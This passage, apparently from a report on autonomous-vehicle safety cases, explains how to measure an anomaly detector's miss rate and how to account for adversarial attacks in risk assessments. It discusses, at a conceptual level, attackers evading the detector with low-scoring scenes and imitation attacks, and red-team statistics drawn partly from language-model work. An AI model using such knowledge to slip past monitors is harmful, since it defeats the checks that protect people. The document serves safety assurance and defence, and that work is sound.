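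The argument for a simple monitor is therefore strongest when danger is easy to define and measure, as with a solid object in the car's path. It is much weaker for a truck carrying traffic lights or a police officer directing cars, because nobody has a short rule that covers such scenes.

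## How can the miss rate be measured when nobody is attacking?

Engineers can measure the detector's miss rate directly by collecting failures of the driving model, running the detector on each one and counting the misses. Suppose they collect n failures and the detector catches them all. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, that probability must be 5% or less:

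(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 299 tests. A detector that misses 1% or more of failures would pass all 299 at most once in 20 attempts. When p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Higher confidence takes more tests. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), which applies the same reasoning to fatal accidents, replaces the 3 with factors from 2.99 to 9.21, and 9.21 corresponds to 99.99% confidence.

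If the detector misses k of the failures, the probability of k or fewer misses must be 5% or less, so n grows.

| Misses in the test | Tests needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Tests needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 773 |

Even a good detector will probably miss some attacks in testing. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 tests without a miss only 22% of the time.

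### Six million hours of driving

In the running example, the driving model fails once per 20,000 hours, so 299 failures take about 6 million hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's in February 2026, would need 200 days if each car drove ten hours a day. An update to the driving model during that time could make the earlier tests outdated. Even showing that the miss rate is below 10% would take 580,000 hours.

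At an average of 30 mph, 6 million hours is about 180 million miles. For comparison, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a whole car would need about 844 million failure-free miles to show a failure rate half that of human drivers, with a safety factor of 2.

Engineers also have to find failures without relying on the detector, because a missed failure produces no alarm. One source is the record of disengagements, the moments when a test car stops driving itself. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) notes that California publishes these records and that researchers count each disengagement as a failure. But a cautious safety driver may take over when the car would have continued safely, and may not notice an error that does no harm.

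The formula also assumes independent tests. Suppose the 299 failures come from 30 storms, and the detector either catches all the failures in a storm or misses them all. The engineers then have only 30 independent tests, which support only a claim that the miss rate is below 9.5%.

### Using evidence from before the road test

Engineers usually start with some knowledge of the detector. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) shows how to combine their prior confidence with road results, using the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence. The paper applies this method to failures per mile, but it also works for a miss rate.

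Suppose engineers are 90% confident before the test that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. The pessimistic assumption is that the rate is exactly 0.1% if they are right and just above 1% if they are wrong. After n tests without a miss,

P(miss rate ≤ 1%) = 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

Confidence reaches 95% after 83 tests. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, they need 569 tests, more than the 299 the simpler formula requires. Bloomfield and colleagues' *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a similar comparison for failures per mile, with the same two starting confidence levels.

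The 90% therefore needs its own evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests using high-quality development, checks against rigorous requirements and failure-free simulation. This evidence is easier to produce for conventional software than for a learned detector, whose engineers already know that it misses some dangers. Failures on the road can also undo the saving. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which does not assume that tests are independent, finds that a single additional failure significantly increases the number of tests required.

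### Simulation, injected faults and targeted sampling

In a simulator, engineers can create hazardous situations instead of waiting for them. The driving model in the example fails in 5% of hazardous situations, so about 6,000 simulated situations would produce 299 failures. This assumes that the driving model and the detector make the same errors on simulated scenes as on real ones. A detector trained on real images may flag every simulated image because it looks artificial, and its miss rate would then appear to be zero. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls simulation necessary, but adds that engineers must justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and check it with some real-world testing.

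Engineers can also inject a fault, such as deleting a pedestrian from the driving model's list of objects, and see whether the detector raises an alarm. They can create as many failures as they like this way, but the failures may not resemble natural ones. If they delete a pedestrian from the list at noon, the image is still ordinary, so a detector that looks for unusual images will not raise an alarm. The driving model is more likely to overlook a pedestrian in darkness or glare, when the image may be unusual. The injected faults would then make the detector look worse than it is, while faults that are easier to spot than natural ones would make it look better.

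Targeted sampling concentrates tests on situations where failures are likely. In the earlier example of common difficulty, all the driving model's failures occurred in the difficult fifth of the situations, where it failed 25% of the time. Engineers who tested only those situations would need about 1,200 of them to get 299 failures. But they have to know which situations are difficult, and they would miss any failure in a situation they considered easy.

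Multilevel splitting can estimate the probability of very rare failures by simulating them in steps. Suppose one simulated drive in ten brings the car fairly close to an undetected pedestrian, and one in ten of those brings it closer still. After six such steps, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 simulations at each step, engineers need 6,000, while random simulation would take several million to produce a few failures. The method needs a good measure of how close a drive is to failure, and it can overlook failures that occur without a near miss first.

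### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dangerous conditions are overrepresented in a targeted test, so engineers have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road. Dong and colleagues do this for image classifiers with a model that divides all possible inputs into m small cells:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell, and λ is the overall error probability. The calculation has four steps:

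1. Choose the cell size. In real image collections, images with different correct labels are at least some minimum distance apart, so a small enough cell should have only one correct label.
2. Estimate how often each cell occurs by fitting a smooth distribution to recorded inputs.
3. Test random inputs from each cell and count the errors.
4. Add up the weighted results and carry the uncertainty of each estimate into a confidence limit for the total.

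Engineers can use the same sum to calculate a detector's miss rate if they also count how often the driving model errs while the detector raises no alarm. The hypothetical table below uses three broad conditions, although real cells would be far smaller.

| Condition | Share of driving | Driving model errs | Driving model errs and detector is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 70% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
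| Rain | 25% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Low sun | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 1.32% | 0.56% |

The miss rate is 0.56 / 1.32, or 42%. Low sun accounts for 5% of the driving but 90% of the undetected errors. If low sun made up 10% of the driving and clear weather 65%, the rate of undetected errors would nearly double, so the result depends heavily on an accurate record of where and when the cars drive.

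Dong and colleagues first tried their model on artificial data, points in a square with two possible labels. With the square divided into 62,500 cells, they estimated the classifier's error probability at 0.489%, with an upper confidence limit of 0.490%. The classifier's error rate on an ordinary test set was 1.8%, far above that limit. One possible reason is that in cells with no recorded data, the model treats the classifier's majority answer as the correct label, so a cell that the classifier gets entirely wrong looks free of errors.

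Photographs have far too many cells to test them all, so the researchers compressed each image to a short list of numbers, estimated frequencies from the lists, and tested slightly altered images around a random sample. Including the altered images can change which classifier looks better. On small colour photographs, the ordinary test error was 8.5% for a conventionally trained classifier and 16.3% for one trained on attacked images. With the altered images included, the estimates were 31.5% for the conventionally trained classifier and 9.7% for the other.

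The case studies included a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and a wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. In both, the estimates stabilised as the researchers sampled more regions. Training on attacked images made the underwater vehicle's classifier more reliable. On the wheeled robot, it reduced a standard accuracy score from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. In a third study, of a medical decision tool with only 11 inputs, the model's estimate agreed with a direct count from 100,000 random samples. This is the best check of the method, but it used far fewer inputs than the many thousands in a camera image.

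Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions, including that the recordings represent real use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. They acknowledge that the recordings often don't represent real use, because engineers collect training data to cover every category well instead of in proportion to its frequency. The model covers only labelling errors, not errors in an object's position or tracking. If a truck were carrying traffic lights, the model would count labelling them "traffic light" as a success, because the label is correct.

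### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

The methods so far measure the miss rate of a finished detector. Conformal prediction instead chooses the threshold so that the miss rate meets a target. Suppose engineers have nine dangerous scenes with anomaly scores of 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12. If a tenth dangerous scene comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. If the detector raises an alarm at any score of 2 or more, it misses the tenth scene only if that scene ranks lowest, which has a probability of 1 in 10. If the alarm starts at 3, the probability is 2 in 10. In general, with N dangerous scenes and the alarm set to start at the k-th lowest score,

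P(miss) = k / (N + 1)

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that engineers therefore cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(N + 1) without raising an alarm at every scene. Its quadcopter tests used 25 unsafe flights, so the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 3.8%. A 5% guarantee requires 19 failure scenes and a 1% guarantee requires 99, which would still take about 2 million hours to collect in the running example.

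This is fewer than the 299 tests above because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the sets of scenes engineers might have collected, and they may have collected an unlucky one. With 19 independent scenes and the threshold at the lowest score, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that none of the scenes came from the lowest-scoring tenth of dangerous scenes, in which case the detector's true miss rate exceeds 10%. To be 95% confident that this particular detector misses less than 5%, engineers need 59 scenes, the same number the zero-miss formula gives.

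*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a system that warns drivers when another vehicle is about to come too close. A network predicted where the other vehicles would go, and the predicted distance served as the score. On recorded drives, the miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe situations caused a warning. Most experiments needed only about 50 dangerous examples.

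The guarantee on misses holds for any score, but with a useless score the detector can meet it only by raising alarms almost everywhere. Luo and colleagues also prove a limit for methods that use only the ranking of the scores. With T dangerous examples and a guaranteed miss rate of ε, the false alarm rate cannot be below 1 − (1 + T)ε. With 19 examples and a required miss rate of 1%, such a method would raise an alarm on at least 80% of harmless scenes.

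Misses may also cluster. The guarantee keeps the chance of a miss low in each dangerous scene, but one miss may make the next more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company whose whole fleet drives through the same fog. They found little clustering in two sets of recorded drives.

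### When the road differs from the calibration data

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that the new scene and the calibration scenes were equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose engineers calibrate on 19 dangerous daytime scenes for a 5% miss rate, but half of the dangerous scenes on the road occur at night. If darkness lowers the scores so that 30% of the dangerous night scenes fall below the threshold, the overall miss rate is (5% + 30%) / 2 = 17.5%. The 5% rate no longer holds because the night scenes are not exchangeable with the daytime calibration scenes. An update to the driving model can also break exchangeability by causing new kinds of failures.

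Luo and colleagues reply that engineers can collect a new calibration set when conditions change, because the method needs few examples. That works if the engineers notice the change and dangerous examples of the new kind turn up before the detector misses one that matters.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes another approach, which needs no calibration data. Its detector monitors software that predicts other vehicles' movements. The software produces M possible futures, and the detector scores each one by how dangerous it is, with higher scores meaning more danger. It raises an alarm when the score of what actually happens is at least as high as M − n of the predicted scores. A vehicle that unexpectedly turns into the car's lane therefore causes an alarm, but one that unexpectedly turns away does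 not.

The paper defines an anomaly as an actual cost in the top share p of the predicted distribution, and proves that

P(false alarm) ≤ P(X ≤ n) and P(miss) ≤ P(X > n)

where X is the number of successes in M independent trials with probability p. The two limits always add up to 1. With M = 20, p = 10% and n = 4, the limit on misses is 4.3%, but the limit on false alarms is 95.7%. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their analysis, since both rates were low in their experiments. A "miss" here also means failing to notice that the cost was unusually high compared with the predictions. If the software had predicted the danger and the car drove into it anyway, the definition would count no anomaly.

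### A robot that reads gauges

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, used conformal thresholds on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that was inspecting gauges. They trained one world model on videos of successful readings and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. They set the two thresholds with 45 videos of successes and 37 of failures. A video counts as an anomaly, such as glare or blur, if it scores above both thresholds. It counts as a success only if it scores below the success model's threshold and above the failure model's.

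The table shows the share of test videos classified correctly, using the error in the world models' predictions as the score.

| Threshold, relative to the calibration scores | Successes | Known failures | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| 95th percentile | 76% | 89% | 77% |
| Highest score | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the threshold makes each model accept more videos of the wrong kind, which makes its successes harder to identify. The researchers chose the 90th percentile after comparing these results, and a fresh set of videos might give a lower figure. All the videos came from one office and one industrial site within a month. Ho and colleagues say they cannot assume the conformal guarantee holds, because the calibration and test data may not be exchangeable. This concern is much greater for a car that drives through a whole city in every season than for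 gauges at two sites.

On the robot, one classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer. That is fast enough for checking a gauge but too slow for driving a car.

### Can anomaly rates predict failure?

An anomaly detector can also help before deployment, by showing where a robot is likely to fail. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects. They used an image generator to edit photographs of normal scenes, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person beside the table. The detector then measured how far each edited image lay from normal images in the internal features of the network that controls the arm. The prediction is simple:

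success rate ≈ 1 − anomaly rate

The arm succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions, so the researchers set the threshold to flag about 35% of normal images. They then compared the predicted success rates with the results of more than 500 real attempts by two control networks under twelve changed conditions. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one network and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height slightly would lower the success rate far more than having a person stand nearby. In the real attempts, the new height cut the first network's success rate to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

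Real photographs of the changed conditions gave no better results than edited ones, with average errors of 20 and 21 points. However, there were only about 20 real images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones.

These results do not give a miss rate. Suppose a robot fails in 40 of 100 attempts and the detector flags 40 other attempts. The predicted success rate of 60% is exactly right, but the detector has missed every failure. An average error of 10 percentage points would also be far too coarse for a car whose driving model fails in 5% of hazardous situations.

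The method is more useful for choosing what to test or record next. The researchers collected about 100 extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions where it predicted the worst performance. After further training, the success rate in those conditions was two to seven times what it had been. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the edits do not change shadows as real lighting does, and that the method cannot account for changes that don't appear on camera, such as a heavier object.

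### Kinds of context that nobody has seen

Context errors are the hardest to measure because every method so far needs examples or a description of what might happen. Engineers can simulate a truck carrying traffic lights only after they have thought of it, and they can calibrate on a situation like the rolling road block only after someone has recorded one.

They can still estimate how often such surprises will occur. Suppose they collect n driving-model failures caused by misread context and sort them into kinds, such as "signal carried as cargo" or "officer overrides the lights". If f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

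P(next failure is of an unseen kind) ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, let pₓ be the probability of kind x. The probability that the n-th failure is of a kind not seen in the first n − 1 is Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once among n failures is n Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this expected number by n gives the probability that the n-th failure is of a new kind.

If 500 failures include 20 kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind is about 20 / 500, or 4%. If the detector misses 1% of failures of known kinds and, in the worst case, every failure of an unseen kind, its overall miss rate is 0.96 × 1% + 4%, or about 5%. More tests on the known kinds could not bring this worst case below 4%.

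Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to kinds that appear too rarely for a model to learn them well. They studied data from wearable motion sensors and 275 hospital admissions, not vehicles. When they defined the kinds finely, about 95% of the data in each collection belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They take the matching figures as evidence of a general pattern, but they calculated them from the observed shares alone, which leaves out kinds that never appeared. The figures also depend on how finely they divided the data.

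In one set of motion recordings, for example, Pal and colleagues went from 14 kinds of activity to 78 by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement, and the share of poorly covered data rose. Similarly, a road scene such as "signal on a truck" may appear ten times if it counts as one kind, but each of the ten may be a kind of its own if the colour of the truck and the time of day also count. The estimate can range from zero, when all context errors count as one kind, to 100%, when every scene counts as unique. Engineers therefore need to group scenes that the detector handles in the same way, but they can only partly know in advance which scenes those are.

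The estimate also assumes that the failures are independent and that future roads resemble past ones. It leaves out any kind of failure that people consistently overlook.

More driving reduces the chance that the next context failure will be of a kind not yet seen, but perhaps slowly. Suppose 1,000 rare kinds each account for 1 in 100,000 context failures, or 1% in total. After 10,000 recorded failures, the chance that the next is an unseen rare kind is still 0.9%, and after 100,000 it is 0.37%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards follow such a pattern, finding enough of the unknown ones before launch may cost more than any company can afford.

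## Can a probability be put on an attack?

Engineers can estimate how often a particular attack succeeds, but they cannot reliably predict how often people will try it. Methods for estimating the probability of natural failures avoid this problem because weather and traffic, unlike attackers, do not target a car's weaknesses.

### An attacker chooses the conditions

In the earlier example with three weather conditions, the driving model erred and the detector raised no alarm in 0.56% of situations. That figure weights each condition by how often it occurs, and low sun, which had by far the highest rate at 10%, made up only 5% of the driving. An attacker who could dazzle the camera at will, with the same effect as low sun, would raise the rate to 10% during the attack. The rate under attack is therefore the highest rate among the conditions the attacker can create, however rarely those conditions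 occur naturally.

A conformal threshold works only if new dangerous scenes resemble the calibration scenes, and an attacker who studies the detector can design scenes that score lower. An attacker can also wait to act until the system has passed its pre-release tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that those tests cannot limit the harm from such an attacker, but that monitoring in service can if an alarm takes the system out of use.

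Finally, an attack that succeeds against one car can succeed across a fleet. Suppose 100 cars with the same software pass an attacker's object in a day. The object has a 60% chance of defeating both the driving model and the detector, and 20% of such defeats cause harm. The expected number of harmful events is 12. But if every car responds to the object in the same way, there is a 40% chance of no harm and a 60% chance of about 20 harmful events. The company would probably stop the fleet before there were that many, but only if it recognised the cause.

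### How often will anyone try?

The rate of harm from attacks has three factors:

rate of harm = attempts per hour × P(attack defeats both systems) × P(harm, given that it does)

Each car's encounter with the attacker's object counts as one attempt, so a single poster on a busy road can produce hundreds.

There is little historical data for estimating the first factor, the attempt rate. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021) reported attacks on vehicle AI only in theory and controlled experiments, and warned that wider use of automation could quickly change this. Waymo's cars have since driven more than 270 million miles, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf). At an average of 30 mph, that is 9 million hours. If nobody had tried to hide an obstacle from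 any of those cars, the formula for zero events would put the attempt rate below one per 3 million hours with 95% confidence. But that calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that the company recognises every attempt.

One person can change the rate of attacks within weeks. Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026, and by late November the police had linked one man to about 30 incidents. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how he stops the cars with his own, traps them with cones and throws eggs at them. Waymo's whole fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 1.6 million hours in 12 weeks, so 30 incidents is about one per 53,000 hours. A forecast based on the fleet's record in August would have missed these incidents, and one based on the November figure would be far too high if the man stopped.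 The district attorney's office declined to bring charges because it found no damage, but charging him might also have changed the rate.

Using cones or eggs against a vehicle takes much less skill than making an adversarial pattern, so we can't infer from these incidents how often people would try such a pattern. The incidents show that attempts cluster around one person's motives, so a fleet-wide average is a poor forecast.

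### What a failed attack shows

The chance of success is easier to study, because a company can have a red team attack its system to find weaknesses. If 299 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 failed attempts with no successes, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur writes about language models, but the arithmetic is the same for cars.

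The limit applies only to attackers and conditions like those in the test. Suppose the red team used printed signs in daylight, and half of the real attempts use another method. The success rate over all attempts could then be as high as 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 100% = 50.5%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly concludes that success against a fixed set of attacks does not show that a language model's defence is robust.

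Engineers also have to count the attempts correctly. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each in response to the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without using anything learned in the first. The table applies this rule to 299 failed attempts.

| How the red team made its 299 attempts | Independent trials | 95% upper limit on success |
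|---|---|---|
| Separately, with unrelated designs | 299 | 1% per attempt |
| With 12 designs, about 25 attempts each | About 88 | About 3.3% per attempt |
| In ten separate adaptive campaigns | 10 | 26% per campaign |
| In one adaptive campaign | 1 | 95% per campaign |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.1 between attempts with the same design. The effective number of trials is then 299 / (1 + 24 × 0.1), a formula that Kaur treats as an approximation.

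A failed campaign is also weak evidence if the team would have failed against almost any detector. Suppose a skilled team beats 90% of weak detectors and 10% of strong ones. If engineers start with a 50% probability that their detector is weak, one failed campaign by this team lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10%. A failed campaign by an unskilled team that beats 15% of weak detectors and 10% of strong ones would lower it only to 49%. To measure a team's skill, engineers can have it attack a detector they know is weak. Kaur notes that AI laboratories often have such systems but almost never report how often their red teams beat these systems.

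A low success rate per attempt may still be too high if the attacker can try many times. An attacker with a 1% chance each time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. Some published success rates count a single try, while others count the best of several. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates can be compared only if they measure comparable things, which depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions and the definition of success.

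### A break-even attempt rate

Engineers can avoid guessing the attempt rate by calculating how high it would have to be to matter. In the running example, the car causes 5 harmful events per million hours without any attacks. If 60% of attempts defeat both systems and 20% of those cause harm, each attempt has a 12% chance of causing harm. Attacks add as much harm as everything else when

attempts per hour = 0.000005 / 0.12 = 1 / 24,000

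A fleet of 2,400 vehicles that each drive 10 hours a day covers 24,000 hours, so it reaches the break-even rate at one attempt a day. Real fleets are already larger. The nearly 4,000 vehicles in Waymo's recall over construction zones, driving the same hours, would reach that rate at about 1.6 attempts a day.

The 60% is illustrative. Physical tests, mostly of only part of a driving system, have produced success rates from almost zero to 100%. The next table shows how the break-even point changes with the success rate. In the last two rows, the attacker causes a false alarm instead of a miss.

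| Attack | Chance of harm per attempt | Break-even rate | Attempts a day, 2,400 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss, 60% success | 12% | 1 per 24,000 hours | 1 |
| Miss, 6% success | 1.2% | 1 per 2,400 hours | 10 |
| Miss, 1% success | 0.2% | 1 per 400 hours | 60 |
| Forced stop on an average road | 0.01% | 1 per 20 hours | 1,200 |
| Forced stop at a dangerous place | 1% | 1 per 2,000 hours | 12 |

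If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 6%, the car can tolerate ten times as many attempts. The last two rows show that engineers cannot simply reuse the average harm from natural false alarms, because an attacker can pick the bend where a stopped car is hardest to see.

### Categories instead of probabilities

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, engineers can assess the risk of an attack without estimating how often one will be attempted. As *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) explains, they rate the damage an attack could do on four levels, from negligible to severe, and its feasibility on another four, from very low to high. They then combine the two ratings, often with a table, into a risk value from 1 to 5. Under a United Nations regulation, a vehicle can't be approved without a risk assessment.

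The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility. In one of its three example methods, engineers add up points for five things the attacker needs. A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies this scale to a hypothetical roadside pattern, for the person who invents it and for someone who copies it from a publication.

| Factor | Inventor | Copier |
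|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24: low feasibility | 5: high feasibility |

For an attack with severe impact, publishing the method would raise the risk value from 3 to 5, even though the car had not changed. Breier and Hou found similar increases for attacks on vehicle electronics. One of their examples could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the method. Because cars stay in service for well over a decade, they recommend rating each attack as if it were carried out by someone copying a published method.

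*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner) applies the standard's process to a camera-based perception network, using three levels instead of four.

| Threat | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | High | Medium | High |
| An object unlike the training data makes the network fail | High | Medium | High |
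| Rapid scene changes slow down perception | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Late perception results delay planning | Medium | Low | Low |

Pavlitska and colleagues rated the sticker's feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The rating helps engineers decide which threats to deal with first, but it cannot replace the attempt rate in the break-even calculation, because an attack rated medium might be attempted ten times a day or not at all in a year. The team calls its ratings subjective because they are based on its own judgement instead of incident data or a wider panel of experts.

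Some of the ratings also depend on detection that nobody measured. Pavlitska and colleagues gave an attack that uses an implausible object a low feasibility rating because a monitored system could detect it. That reason no longer holds if the attacker can prevent the monitor from raising an alarm.

The standard's own calculation has the opposite weakness, because it has no separate term for detection. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated false data on a car's internal network. The best detector flagged 66 to 100% of the attacked samples in four conventional attacks, but no detector flagged more than 2.4% in an attack that imitated normal data. The standard's calculation gave all five attacks the maximum risk value of 5. When they added a factor for the share of samples that the best detector missed, the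 imitation attack scored 4.9 and the others between 1.0 and 2.4. This factor probably still overstates the risk from the conventional attacks, because a detector that flags 66% of the samples would almost certainly raise an alarm at some point.

### Leaving attacks out

Without a reliable attempt rate, engineers disagree about where attacks belong in a car's safety case. One option is to argue that attacks are irrelevant to the intended use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) does this for a driverless regional train with camera software that finds the track. The train's risk analysis had rated it extremely unlikely that anyone would design images to control the system's behaviour, so the researchers considered only natural disturbances, such as bad weather and dust on the lens. They still require a written argument for the exclusion, approved by experts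 in safety, AI and the railway.

This position is strongest when an attacker has an easier way to do the same damage. Breier and Hou consider an attack irrelevant if another attack can cause all the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. Someone who wants to damage one car can throw a stone at it, which takes less time and skill than designing a pattern. Safety engineers do not calculate how often someone will cut a car's brake lines.

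But a copied pattern may work on every car with the same software, whereas a stone damages one car and a saboteur needs access to each set of brakes. If it does, the damage is not the same and Breier and Hou's test fails. The exclusion also needs evidence that attempts will stay rare, and Schnitzer and colleagues give no figure for "negligibly small". In the running example, a robotaxi company would have to show that attempts will stay well below one per 24,000 hours. The incidents in Denver show how fast such evidence can go out of date. The exclusion is therefore easier to defend for a single train than for a fleet of thousands of cars.

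### A separate cybersecurity case

Another option is to put attacks in a separate argument. ISO/SAE 21434 recommends a "cybersecurity case" for this purpose, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). Security specialists can then use categories where they have no rates, and when someone publishes a new attack, they can revise their argument without reopening the whole safety case. They can also keep details from attackers. Above all, separation prevents engineers from adding a guess about attackers to a measured failure rate and presenting the total as measured.

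The main objection to separate safety and security documents is that both teams depend on the same anomaly detector. If the safety team raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, it also makes the detector easier to evade. Each team may also assume that the other has covered the detector's miss rate under attack. Pavlitska and colleagues argue that a neural network's weaknesses cause failures that neither a safety analysis nor a security analysis fully covers, and propose a joint process. Separate documents can still work if the safety case lists every security claim it relies on and someone checks those claims after each change to the detector.

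### Conditional claims in the safety case

The third option is to include attacks in the safety case but state the conditions under which each claim holds. A pedestrian suffers the same injury whether the car failed to detect them because of glare or because of a sticker, so a claim that the car is acceptably safe should cover both. Pavlitska and colleagues note that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, lists adversarial weaknesses among the problems of neural networks.

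With the figures above, such a claim could have two parts. The first is that attackers who use printed objects and have no access to the car's software defeat both systems in at most 1% of attempts. The second is that these attacks add less than 5 harmful events per million hours as long as there is less than one attempt per 400 hours. A red team can test the first part, and the company can use the second to see what attempt rate should worry it.

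Supporters of exclusion can reply that the conditions leave out the attackers who matter most, such as someone with a stolen copy of the software. That is a fair criticism of the claim's scope, but a gap is easier to challenge when it is stated. Supporters of separation can object that people will quote the 1% and forget the conditions, and that the company cannot count attempts that look like ordinary faults. For a large fleet, a combination is probably best, with the conditional claim in the safety case and the evidence that its conditions hold in the cybersecurity case.

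The uncounted attempts remain a problem in any arrangement. The company could monitor all harmful events, whatever their cause, and withdraw the cars if there are too many, but this takes a long time when harm is rare. At 5 events per million hours, the company would expect 3.6 harmful events in 30 days across its fleet of 2,400 vehicles, or 7.2 if attacks doubled the risk. But seven or more events would also occur in about 7% of months without any attacks, so one month's count could not show whether attacks had raised the risk. The company would also need to watch for signs that occur more often than harm, such as several cars braking late or raising alarms at the same spot.

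## How do the numbers enter a safety case, and how much confidence do they give?

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under these rules, a manufacturer must present a safety case, run a safety management system (audited procedures covering the car's whole life) and monitor its cars in service. The detector's measured error rates can be evidence in the safety case.

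The forum adopted two texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the EU members. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to use it. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the binding regulation is still formally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting parties on July 30, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

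### What the UN rules ask of a detector

The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

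Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the template, lists the requirements most relevant to an anomaly detector. The system must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its driving, and it must not cause a collision. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, including the roads, weather, lighting and traffic. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. A company may therefore use an anomaly detector or another method to detect that the car is leaving its domain or that the driving model is failing, but it must argue that the method works well enough.

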